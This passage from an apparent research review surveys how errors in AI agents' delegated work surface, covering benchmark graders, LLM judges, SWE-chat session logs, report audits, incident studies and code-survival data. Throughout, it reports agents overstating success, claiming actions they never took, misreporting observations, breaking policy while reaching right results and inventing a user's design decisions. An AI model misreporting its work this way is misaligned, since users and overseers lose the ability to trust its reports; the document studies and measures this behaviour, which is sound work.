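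Other warning signs available when a change is accepted are weak too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and found that the ones that later needed a fix had looked nearly the same as the rest. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits, or saved steps, in the change.

Project maintainers apply a stricter standard than tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, along with human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for how strict the four maintainers were, METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written changes that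 passed the tests.

Maintainers also rejected working code for poor style, so the rejection rate is not an error rate. The agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model tested dates from 2025. Many of these rejections would matter less to a firm that wants working code and doesn't plan to maintain it.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Weak tests could let incomplete fixes pass in 4.1% of tasks according to one review and 9.4% according to another. Other tasks had unclear or misleading instructions, or tests that required details the instructions never mentioned. A failed test therefore needs investigation before it is counted as the agent's error.

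### Right results by forbidden routes

A check of the final state can also miss errors. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, that had reached the right result. They counted a run as a corrupt success if the agent had broken the company's policy, misdescribed that policy, misreported data, claimed to have done something it hadn't, disregarded the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

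| Agent | Retail: right result | Retail: right result and procedure | Airline: right result | Airline: right result and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the type of service. In retail, Mistral did better than Kimi when only results counted, but worse when procedure counted too.

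The agents broke the rules in different ways. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds in its messages, even though the database ended up correct. GPT-5 sometimes got a customer's confirmation for an action and then never carried it out. The benchmark didn't detect this when its success criteria didn't require the action.

Cao and colleagues gave the judge in this experiment, GPT-5, the policy, the expected solution and a set of narrow questions. This help may make the choice of judge less surprising after Advani's results. They read all 131 corrupt successes the judge had flagged in the airline runs and confirmed about 94% of them, so its flags were usually right. That figure doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, whereas Advani's AUROC also falls when a judge misses a false success.

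The violations also differ in severity. Calling a ticket "forfeited" when the policy calls it "non-refundable" is harmless, and the researchers counted such cases as mistakes by the judge. Among the remaining violations, a small misstatement disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. A firm using this kind of check would need to decide which violations should block a delivery.

### Reading the account or inspecting the result

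Comparing the database with the correct state catches every false success in Advani's data, because Advani used that comparison to identify the failed runs. It would miss all of the corrupt successes. A refund agent therefore needs one check that looks for the refund in the payment system and another that compares the agent's messages and actions with the company's rules.

Inspecting an agent's result directly is usually more accurate than reading about it. A document can look right in a screenshot even when one of its settings is wrong. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two checks on 120 runs in which agents operated ordinary software. A program that read the exact state of each application agreed with human reviewers on 113 runs, while an LLM judge that read the agent's record and looked at screenshots agreed on 95.

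However, someone has to write the program and define the correct state. That is worth doing for a weekly task, but for a one-off analysis it may take longer than the analysis itself. Sometimes it is enough to run a partial check that doesn't require knowing the full answer, such as comparing row counts after a migration or, as RADAR does, rejecting a join that has no pairing condition.

An LLM judge with tools is a possible compromise. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored the files, databases and office documents that agents had left behind and let judges inspect them. For search tasks, the judges could look things up online. The researchers scored the verdicts by F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

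| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 75.1, the highest of the judges without tools, so access to the evidence made up for using a weaker model. The gains were largest for presentations (31 and 25 points) and smallest for databases (2 and 6 points). Letting DeepSeek take more steps to inspect the work raised its scores, but making the judges reason for longer did not reliably help.

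Even with tools, the judges made many mistakes. They still had to decide what to inspect and what would count as a correct result. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (November 2026) still finds that the gains from such judges are uneven.

### Tracing claims back to evidence

Another approach is to make the agent's report easier for a person to check. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system that records an agent's session and links each claim in the final message to the actions, files and tests behind it. A reviewer can go directly from a claim such as "all tests pass" to the test results, instead of reading the whole session.

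In one demonstration, GPT-5.5 added a route-finding function to a software library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points on a map, added a safeguard and wrote another test for it. The final message reported one passing test run, but the trace showed which test covered which part of the code, so a reviewer could see how much of the code the reported success applied to.

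Kim and colleagues described only two such demonstrations and did not measure how many errors reviewers catch with the system. The record of messages and tool calls is reliable, but a language model infers the links between claims and evidence and can get them wrong. The links, like a list of sources, may also not show a requirement the agent never considered. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, which checks the work reports of coding agents, addresses a similar problem.

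Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested an agent on a related task: comparing written claims with the evidence supplied for them and sending doubtful claims back to the author. On 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections, the agent flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 that had contradictory, missing or mixed evidence (89%). It also flagged 295 of the 900 that the evidence supported (33%).

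Those collections contain a far higher proportion of bad claims than a typical report. If an agent's report contained 50 claims, five of them unsupported, a checker with the same error rates would flag about 19, but only about four of those would be unsupported.

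## Logs of real sessions between developers and agents

Researchers chose the tasks in nearly all the experiments so far, so those experiments can't show how often agents misreport their work on the tasks people ordinarily give them. Logs of real sessions come closer, because they record what someone asked for, what the agent did and what it said afterwards. But these tasks have no answer key, so researchers have to rely on the developer's objections or compare the agent's claims with the rest of the log.

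Much of this evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from developers who had installed a tool that publishes their conversations with coding agents next to their code on GitHub. The collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories (each a project's code and its history). It also records how much agent-written code remains in the finished project.

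### Counting objections

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, and the rest came from developers who had saved their chat histories with another tool, SpecStory, and published them. In about 12,200 sessions, the developer used an assistant inside a code editor. In the others, the developer instructed an agent from the command line, which usually means delegating larger pieces of work.

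The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. It then rejected 46% of them in a second pass, leaving 16,118. Some of the rejected episodes involved faults the developer had never complained about. Others involved work the agent was said to have skipped but might have done outside the recorded chat. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

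| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. About 3,640 episodes involved a misreport, usually a premature claim of success. In one, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer tried it and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

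That was a downstream discovery, and it is in the data only because it happened during the session and the developer mentioned it. Tang and colleagues count only errors that a developer objected to, so they exclude by design any error that nobody noticed, however serious. They also miss errors that a developer noticed and fixed without comment. People are more likely to complain about a broken instruction than about a small coding mistake they can correct in seconds, so the table overstates the share of broken instructions relative to small coding mistakes.

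The number of objections also depends heavily on how each study defines them. Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. They treat several messages about one problem as a single episode and keep only episodes with clear evidence. Baumann and colleagues counted every message that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, and found that users pushed back in about 46% of their messages.

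### Why so few agents seem to correct themselves

Of the 16,118 episodes, 1,504 (9.33%) had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.52%, the developer took over; and in 2.99%, the agent corrected itself unprompted.

The data include an episode only if the developer objected, so they would usually miss a mistake that the agent noticed and repaired before replying. Agents therefore probably catch more than 3% of their own mistakes. Judging by these figures, though, they seldom fix a mistake that has reached the developer unless the developer points it out. Agents corrected incorrect commands more often, in about a fifth of the resolved episodes, probably because they saw an error message at once.

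About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, while 11 caused damage that was hard to undo. But someone noticed the problem in every episode, often before it could spread, so the figures are weak evidence of how much harm unnoticed errors cause.

### A growing share of a shrinking total

From February 2025 to April 2026, developers objected less often per message, while the share of objections that involved a misreport grew. The larger share doesn't show that misreports became more common, because there were fewer objections per message overall. For example, if objections fell from 12 to 6 per 100 messages while the share involving a misreport rose from 20% to 27%, objections to misreports would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 per 100 messages.

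The evidence that misreports make up a growing share of episodes is also weaker than it first appears. They made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.4% in editor sessions, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, which may explain some of the growth. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The share of episodes involving broken instructions rose significantly in both.

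The same shift may explain part of the fall in objections, since developers objected about 5 times per 100 messages on the command line, compared with 13 in editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that training has rewarded working code more than honest reporting. This would fit the earlier argument about graders, but the logs aren't enough to test their suggestion.

### Checking reports that nobody complained about

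Yang and colleagues audited work reports whether or not the developer had objected. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. Removing unsuitable reports left 435.

One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool results, and another checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them, for instance in its scope or conditions. They did not call a claim unfaithful just because there was no test, and they left it unresolved if the relevant evidence was missing.

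They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 33% to 42%. They found one such claim in 62 reports, two in 43, and three or more in 57.

The scores that Yang and colleagues published for their detection program can also be used to calculate a rate per claim. Of 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports, 484 were unfaithful, or about one in five. At least 336 of those were in the 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims, while most reports had none that the researchers could identify.

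Yang and colleagues describe the 37% rate as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report from a short session was more likely to be selected than one from a long session. They also didn't count unresolved claims as unfaithful, which could make the rate too low.

The 37% figure also doesn't measure the share of faulty work. The agent that miscounted its to-do files had created them correctly, and a faithful report can describe work that contains a silent error. The rate is lower than the 55% in OverclaimBench, but that experiment used long reviews designed to provoke misleading reports.

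### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues classified unfaithful claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They found 395 such claims in 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreports. The records were clear enough to classify 339 of them.

| Kind | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100 |
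| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent announced "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording, though it had not ruled out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version |

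Some claims belong to more than one kind. The agents had usually made real edits or run real tests, but claimed more than that work showed. This makes their reports harder to doubt, because a developer who checks whether the tests ran will find that they did.

The shares describe false claims that a user caught and an agent admitted were wrong. A user can easily see that a button doesn't work, but may be unable to judge an explanation of why there was no sound. Faulty explanations could therefore be more common among claims that nobody challenged.

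### An index migration reported as complete

One of these cases is the database migration mentioned at the start, in which the agent's code left some tables without the indexes that the developer wanted on all new, rebuilt and recovered tables. The code first checked a table's keys, the columns that identify each row or link it to another table. If a key already combined several columns, as the new design required, the code stopped before the step that added indexes. A table that had the new kind of key but was missing its indexes would therefore never get them.

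The two tests that passed evidently didn't cover such a table. The fault might also have been hard to recognise in use, because a missing index typically slows a search without changing its result. Users might have complained about a slow database without anyone suspecting the migration. In this case the user questioned the report, and a rereading of the code exposed the problem.

The developer could have designed a better acceptance check by working from the request instead of the agent's tests. This would have meant creating one table in each condition the request covered, including one with the new key and no indexes, then running the migration and listing each table's indexes.

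### What it costs to challenge a false claim

Yang and colleagues followed 286 challenged cases from the report to the last activity that dealt with the problem:

| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded agent and tool time | 12.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The time excludes the gaps between the agent's answer and the user's next message, when the user may be reading, testing or doing something else. Users could therefore have spent much more time than this.

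But some of this work would have been necessary even after an honest report. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user saw that the pull request (the proposed change awaiting review) still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading to a different branch before discovering that the pull request was linked to another copy of the project. If it had first reported that the pull request hadn't updated, it would still have had to find the right copy, but the user wouldn't have had to discover the problem.

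Users were also less happy in these sessions. Yang and colleagues labelled 40% of the users' messages as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Excluding the messages that first challenged a claim, the figure was still 31%. They didn't match the two groups by task, so some of the difference may come from frustration with broken software rather than with the false claim about it.

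### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work before it. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares them with the record using the four kinds above as a guide, and gives a verdict with evidence for each. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. These counts follow from the published rates:

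| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Share of flags that were right | 91% | 79% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as a macro-F1 of 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the simple request. Macro-F1 averages a method's performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. A team that ran FaithDetector on 100 similar reports could expect about 113 flags, about 10 of them false alarms, and about 15 missed unfaithful claims.

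In one report, the agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector detected this error and the simple request didn't. One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a claim that installing a package had created a certain file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, but the researchers accepted it because installation normally creates that file.

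These results are much better than those of Advani's LLM judges, but the judges had the harder job of determining whether the task had succeeded. FaithDetector checks only whether the record supports a claim, so it would have no basis for flagging a wrong total that a database returned and the agent repeated accurately.

The test may also overstate how well the detector works. The researchers scored only flags on claims they had labelled, and they warn that their labels may share the detector's errors. They haven't tested the detector on private company projects.

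### Comparing the complaints with the audit

An earlier section described how a firm could estimate u, the share of errors that come to light, by comparing complaints with a random audit. The SWE-chat studies provide both kinds of count on related data, but the counts aren't comparable enough for that calculation.

Yang and colleagues' 1,221 complaint cases almost certainly all come from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in Tang and colleagues' data. Yang and colleagues don't say this outright, but they studied only SWE-chat. The number is also plausible, because the published percentages imply about 1,510 misreport episodes across all command-line sessions, and about 70% of those sessions came from SWE-chat.

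| | Complaints | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,785 | 435 |
| What counts as one | An episode in which the developer objected to a misreport | A report with at least one unfaithful claim |
| Number found | 1,221 | 162 |
| Rate | 21 per 100 sessions | 37 per 100 reports, one report per session |

At most 21% of sessions contained a complaint, and fewer did if any session had more than one. The audit checked one report per session and found a problem in 37% of sessions. Checking every report would have found problems in at least as many. Unfaithful claims therefore seem to be more common in this collection than objections to them.

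It isn't known how much more common unfaithful reports are than developers' objections to them. If each session had one report, 100 sessions would contain about 37 unfaithful reports and 21 objections, so developers would object to 57% of unfaithful reports. If each session had four reports, all as unreliable as the sampled ones, there would be about 149 unfaithful reports and still 21 objections, or one objection for every seven. The audit also left out sessions that the researchers had used to develop their method, and those sessions may have included many of the known complaints. A developer may also notice a small false claim and decide not to mention it.

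A direct estimate would require reading the rest of the session after each of the 162 unfaithful reports and counting how often the developer objected to the false claim. The count would still miss errors discovered after the session, but both numbers would describe the same reports.

A second audit, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* by the AI research lab Transluce, also looked for problems whether or not anyone had complained. It used Claude Opus 5 to judge whether agents had "oversold" their work, meaning that a reasonable user reading only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better verified than the evidence showed. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions.

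This is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but the methods differ too much for the agreement to mean much. A whole session is more likely to contain a false claim than a single report is, but Transluce ignored claims too minor to mislead anyone. Still, both audits suggest that misleading claims are common in SWE-chat, occurring in more than a few per cent of sessions.

Most cases of overselling were not very serious. Transluce rated 1.8% of the sessions as severe, meaning the overselling was blatant or had major consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design and record the answers, but the question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented a specific choice for each, saved these as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user noticed because they couldn't remember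 being asked anything. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working", though the link was on a page the agent couldn't open without logging in.

### What users' public posts can show

Session logs can't capture an error that someone discovers a week later, but people sometimes describe such errors online. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used GPT-5.1 to find those describing an agent that had handled delegated work badly. The model identified 4,367 such posts, which described 6,623 failures in 23 categories. In a sample that people checked, the model's labels were right 95% of the time, but it found only about two thirds of the failures.

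In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent reported doing something it hadn't done. That percentage covers only failures people chose to write about, so it doesn't measure how many tasks went well. The researchers also excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task, so many ordinary wrong answers are missing.

The Reddit posts don't even show which failures are more common. Mittal and colleagues gave each of 73 experienced users written examples of failures from five categories and asked whether they had experienced anything similar. How widely users recognised a category was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit, with a rank correlation of 0.03.

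People's unaided memories were no better. When the researchers first asked participants to recall a failure, only about half described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read an example said they had experienced it. A survey asking whether an agent has ever misreported its work will therefore probably undercount such cases unless it includes concrete examples.

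Even with examples, people can report only what they noticed. Participants more often reported experiencing the kinds of failure they considered easy to notice. Those kinds may be more frequent, or people may have encountered the others just as often without realising.

Posts are more useful for showing that a kind of failure exists and how people respond to it. Participants who had experienced misreporting often said they would now check the work themselves. One, whose agent had changed more than they asked, made a habit of reading the changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

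### Whose sessions these are

Transluce also ran its judge on 3,627 of its own coding sessions and found overselling in 5.7% of them, about a sixth of the SWE-chat rate. Only 0.1% were severe. The reason for the gap is unclear because the two groups of sessions differed in tasks, users and possibly models, but the comparison does show that a firm's own rate can be far from 35%.

The developers in SWE-chat volunteered to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. The SpecStory users had also made their histories public. Private company projects are missing, and abandoned sessions may have left no published log, which would hide some of the worst failures. The models are also no longer current. Claude models produced about 95% of the labelled responses in the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used, and those sessions ended in April 2026.

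Nearly all of this evidence concerns code. A developer can often run a program and see it fail within minutes, as happened with the missing database column. Someone who receives a market analysis may have no comparable way to test it, so complaints would probably reveal even fewer of the errors in that kind of work.

Language models also made many of the labels. GPT-5.4's labels for the kind of problem matched those of experts in 84% of a sample of 100 episodes checked by Tang and colleagues. In 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340, though both models could have missed the same ones. People labelled the 435 reports in the audit by Yang and colleagues, but they had to judge the claims from the logs alone because they couldn't restore the original software and run it again.

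## How errors surfaced after the work was accepted

Session logs don't include errors discovered after the session ends. Some researchers have followed AI work for longer, either by documenting incidents in a system already in use or by tracking code after a project has accepted it. Wu's study of incidents comes closest to directly measuring how long silent errors last and who notices them.

### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

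Wu studied a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. Its scheduled jobs, about 40 in all, collect material, summarise it with language models and send the results through WhatsApp and Discord. The study covers failures between April 9 and June 2 that reached the live system while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy. By the end, those indicators included 4,286 tests of the code and 827 checks that the system followed its own rules.

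The 22 incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70% of them, a person noticed the problem by reading what the assistant had sent, for instance because a digest seemed shallow or an analysis hadn't arrived. Tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test catches at once doesn't count as silent. In Wu's experience, noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

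The delay had little to do with how complicated the faulty code was. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. macOS also denied the diagnostic tools access, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved some notes in a file that happened to control the assistant's replies. The model then answered every message with a code word that another program deleted before sending, so the user got no replies.

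### How an error page became an industry analysis

In one incident, the assistant invented a news story:

1. An overnight job was looking for common themes in about 290 notes, one of which contained a malformed character from a web page.
2. The character cut off a request to a language model halfway through, and the server replied with an error message.
3. The program wrote the error message to the same output channel as its results, so the next step saved the message as a finding.
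4. A language model received the saved findings and looked for a theme. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", naming a well-known site that hosts AI models.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. Every program had worked as its author intended, so no test failed, and the analysis contained no trace of the error message. The most important fix was a single instruction that sent error messages to a separate channel. A check that traced each finding to one of the notes would also have stopped the story.

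### Mostly ordinary software faults

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1, plus six smaller events | A messaging app split long messages at an undocumented limit |
| Wrong assumptions in the code | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
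| Errors hidden or stripped of their cause | 5 | An alert said "Bad Gateway" when the real cause was a used-up quota |
| Fabricated output | 4 | The platform crisis |
| Forgotten steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Only four of the 22 incidents were fabrications, and a language model wrote three of those. In the fourth, a model call failed and a simple backup script sent leftover headings as a weekly review, but recorded that a model had written it. A few other incidents began with a model's mistake, such as saving notes in the control file or leaving out a line that a program expected, which gave messages to the user the wrong titles. But most of the 22 could have happened in a system with no AI. The 70% and the 60 days therefore reflect the software around the models at least as much as the models' own work.

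### Checks that stop repeats

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the system's rule checks could have prevented. The checks in place before each incident would not have fully prevented any of the 15, though they would have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would block at least half of a repeat in 13 cases (87%). In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

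Wu concludes that such checks prevent old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. This is plausible, but the 0% is weak evidence for it, because the study includes only failures that the existing checks had missed and so leaves out any they prevented. The 87% is also the operators' judgement of their own new checks, not a count of repeats the checks stopped.

For months, 67 of the checks ran no code and passed every time. The operators found out when they broke a rule on purpose to test a new check and nothing happened.

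Fixing one instance of a fault was often not enough. The operators added a missing line to one script, but two days later they found the same line missing from eight others, because an automatic tool had introduced the same mistake. By the end of the study, no fault had returned after the operators wrote a program to search the whole codebase for it.

These results come from one system over eight weeks. Wu designed and runs it, and classified the incidents with Claude, which had also helped build the system and draft the paper. No independent reviewer checked the classification. The owner set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output, which most users wouldn't do. The results exclude failures that nobody had discovered by June, so the longest delays may well exceed 60 days.

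### What code survival measures

There is more evidence for code because projects keep a full history of every change. SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, compared the lines that agents wrote during a session with the lines that developers then committed to the project. The share of agent-written code that survived into a commit was 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data and 59.4% in the September release. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed, with the later release covering 707 repositories instead of 205 and a smaller share of Claude Code sessions.

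A commit is roughly the point at which the developer accepts the code, so neither figure covers errors that surfaced later. They don't measure errors before that point either. Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' lines in the September data, but some of that code may have worked. Developers may try two designs and keep one, remove a temporary test or drop a feature. In 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers examined, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, which confirms that developers had discarded it but not that it was wrong.

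Code that survives can still be faulty. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. But the commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The researchers counted them by running an automatic scanner on the code from before and after each commit, and some may be false alarms. More of the agents' code may have survived because these developers looked at it less closely.

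### Repairs and reverts after merging

Projects accept a change by merging it into their main code. If a merged change turns out to be faulty, someone can repair it with another change or undo it completely by reverting it. *Who Finishes the Job?* and *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) counted repairs in open-source projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared reverts of commits by three agents with reverts of human commits in the same projects. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied reverts at Google.

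| Outcome | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Merged change repaired by a later change within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Line altered by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Commit reverted: Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Commit reverted: OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Commit reverted: Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Change reverted at Google | About 0.9 times the human rate | |

The first row comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* and the second from Xia and Miller. Both studies found that agent code needed more repairs, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller followed 182 projects for about a year and found a 49% higher rate of corrective changes to agent-written lines (interval 5% to 112%). Security fixes and reverts were also more frequent for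 agent code, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Tracking lines has another weakness, which also affects human code. A bug fix may change a correct line next to a faulty one. If the fault is an omission, such as a missing permission check, the fix may only add a line, so no original line counts as corrected.

Agents look better when judged by reverts, except for OpenHands. Reverts mostly capture faults serious and obvious enough for someone to undo the whole change, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that they can also result from a redesign. At Google, AI-written changes failed the automatic build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, so the build caught many faults before the code was in use. That may be why AI-written changes were reverted slightly less often, even though they were typically more than twice as long.

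Google's monitoring also found a problem that neither the build nor a revert would show. Over about a year, compute use grew by 31% for functions written mostly by AI and 25% for those written mostly by humans. Memory use grew by 36% and 25%, respectively. A function that copies data unnecessarily still returns the right answer, so its users would probably never notice. However, Tran and colleagues counted agents' code together with autocomplete suggestions, so the results don't describe delegated work alone.

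### Who found the faults

Project histories usually record who repaired a fault but not who noticed it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent product that made a faulty change also made 69.6% of the repairs, and people made 27.4%. Xia and Miller found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, but they counted altered lines over a much longer period. In either study, a developer could have seen a page crash and told the agent to fix it, and the history would show only the agent's repair.

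Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the commit just before each human bug fix in the same file. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as expected from its share of all commits. This suggests that it introduces few faults, but the count includes only repairs by people. If agents make most of the repairs to their own changes, the count leaves out most of the evidence of their errors.

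Agent-written code is also hard to identify. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by combining several methods, but a search for Claude Code's own account found only 3.3% of them. Any agent code that still went undetected counts as human, which would tend to hide a difference between agent and human code.

### How the method can decide the result

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. The researchers analysed the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, measuring how soon someone changed a line for any reason. Code from agents that worked under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code whichever method the researchers used.

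The result for Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, depended on whether the researchers treated each line of code as independent. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three showed this. Audits have the same problem when errors come in groups, as described earlier.

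It is also hard to tell which changes are repairs. In the researchers' earlier study, one version of a keyword search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits, which made agent code seem to receive far more preventive maintenance than human code. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits. The 49% difference is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

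### Incidents in live products

There is little controlled evidence on whether AI-written code causes more failures in products in use. According to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*, the software company Cortex found that changes per developer rose by 20% and incidents per change by about 23%, which together imply about 48% more incidents per developer. These figures don't separate AI-written changes from others, so the cause could be faster work or less review of all code.

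The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports a rise in outages at Amazon's retail business caused by the company's own AI agents. Junior engineers there now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. The newsletter also reports that paying customers noticed a fault on the Claude website that nobody at Anthropic had noticed. Outages are among the easiest errors to notice, so even a complete count of them would reveal little about code that keeps running but gives wrong results.

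### Why a short follow-up misses errors

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, half of the repairs within 30 days came in the first week. It would be easy to conclude that most faults surface quickly, but a 30-day study can't see the later ones. Suppose a firm accepts an accounting program with 100 faults, each of which someone notices the first time the faulty part runs:

| Part of the program | Faults | Found after 14 days | After 30 days | After 180 days | After a year |
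|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs daily | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Runs at the end of each month | 30 | 14 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Runs at the end of each year | 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Handles a case that has not come up | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 62 | 70 | 80 |

The figures are averages over possible starting dates. Only eight more faults surface between day 30 and day 180, so the firm might think it had found nearly all of them when 30 remained undiscovered. In practice, people also overlook wrong results, which makes the delays longer. The count of 19 regressions after the Bun port also covers only the first eight weeks, so more may surface.

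A short follow-up can also change a comparison. In the earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, agent and human lines were changed at almost the same rate in the first 14 days after merging. Over the full period of at least five months, the rate was 17% lower for agent lines. The study counted all changes, not just repairs, but a two-week study of repairs could mislead in the same way.

A short study can miss security flaws because the program works normally until someone attacks it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes AI-written code that ran other programs in an unsafe way. A human maintainer corrected it three weeks later, so a two-week follow-up would have counted the code as sound. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 22.7% of the problems automatic scanners could detect in agents' code were still in the latest version of the project.

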